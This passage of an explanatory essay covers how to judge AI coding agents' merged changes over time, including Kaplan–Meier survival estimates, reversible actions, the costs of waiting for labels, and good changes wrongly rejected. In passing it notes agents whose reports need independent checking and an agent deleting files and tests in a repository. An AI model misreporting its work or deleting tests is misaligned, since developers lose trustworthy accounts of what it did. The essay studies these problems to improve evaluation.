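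Developers can also wait before assigning the label. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, a one-week wait would have caught half of the fixes that came within 30 days, so the first week of waiting catches more fixes than any later week. A week is still too short for some faults, such as an error in a program that runs once a year, which may stay hidden for 11 months.

When recent changes have not had time to fail, a simple count makes them look too good. Suppose a team has merged 100 changes, half of them 60 days ago and half 30 days ago. Developers undo 10 of the 100 within the first 30 days, five from each half. Of the 45 older changes that remain, they undo nine in the following 30 days. A simple count finds that 81 of 100 have lasted. But a change has a 90% chance of lasting the first 30 days and an 80% chance of lasting the next 30, so the estimated chance of lasting 60 days is

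0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) uses a statistical technique called the Kaplan–Meier method to follow agents' code. Lines that nobody has changed by the end of the study count as *censored*, meaning they lasted at least that long but what happened to them later is unknown. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues instead excluded changes with less than 30 days of data from their main figures. That avoids treating unfinished cases as successes, but it removed about half of Claude Code's merged changes, which were mostly recent.

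The correction assumes that recent changes will last about as well as older ones did, which may be false if the team has switched to a new model. It also estimates a rate without identifying which changes will fail. In the example with 90 passing changes, a developer could give each a training reward of 72/90, or 0.8, instead of 1. This would be right on average, but careful and careless changes would get the same reward. To separate them early, the developer would need a surrogate that predicts which changes will last.

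### Keeping a way back

While a verdict is provisional, an agent can choose reversible actions. The agent in Chang's repository example could move files to an archive instead of deleting them. Developers can give a new version to 1% of users and keep the old one running for everyone else. Chang's proposed controller includes a "reversible holding action" for when the evidence is insufficient.

Most software projects keep a history of every change, so developers can usually recover deleted tests if they notice the loss. But they can't use that history to take back a sent email or a leaked password. Even a reversible change gets harder to undo as other work comes to depend on it. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, 61% of the later tasks involved a file that an earlier change had altered. If developers remove the first change after a month, they may have to repair the later ones too.

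### What waiting costs

A team that merges 20 changes a day and waits 30 days before confirming them has 600 provisional changes at any time. Someone has to track them, and reviewers are already short of time at companies like the one He and colleagues studied. If the team also holds back the changes until they are confirmed, users go without the improvements for that time. Delaying a security fix could do more harm than a minor fault in the new code.

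Delay also makes training data older. If a developer replaces its model every three months and waits 180 days for results, every label describes a model that is at least one version out of date. The labels may still be useful, but they are least informative about behaviour that only the newest model shows.

As time passes, developers make more changes to code for reasons unrelated to its quality. A customer may ask for something different, or the company may drop the feature. In Rahman and colleagues' corrected estimates, about three quarters of later modifications were not bug fixes. A training process that treated every later modification as a sign of failure would therefore penalize a lot of sound work.

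These drawbacks are a reason to improve the measure before extending the wait. Better tests and independent checks of agents' reports can remove errors on the first day, and most of the errors that researchers could trace to a cause were of this kind. Developers can then reserve long waits for faults that no test could reveal in advance and for labels that are hard to reverse, such as training rewards.

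### Sound work labelled a failure

Developers can mistakenly reject a good change. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already accepted all of them. In a small check of changes that had failed the automatic tests, METR found a valid fix for one of 27 problems.

Unmerged pull requests are a particularly poor guide to the quality of an agent's work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Of those that developers closed without merging, 22.1% had become unnecessary because another pull request solved the problem, and 9.2% had gone inactive. Tests had failed in 18.1%, and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Training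 that counted every rejection as a failure would discourage many sound fixes.

Some approaches also take time to work. In He and colleagues' study, a company's output hardly changed when its technology chief announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. A manager who judged the programme in its first few weeks could reasonably have cancelled it.

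A good change wrongly judged a failure can be harder to discover than a bad change wrongly judged a success. Developers keep using a change they believe is good, so its faults can show up later. Once they abandon an approach, they get no further evidence about it, so waiting longer won't reveal the mistake. To find these mistakes, they have to try some rejected approaches again, for example by running a small random sample of discarded changes through better tests.
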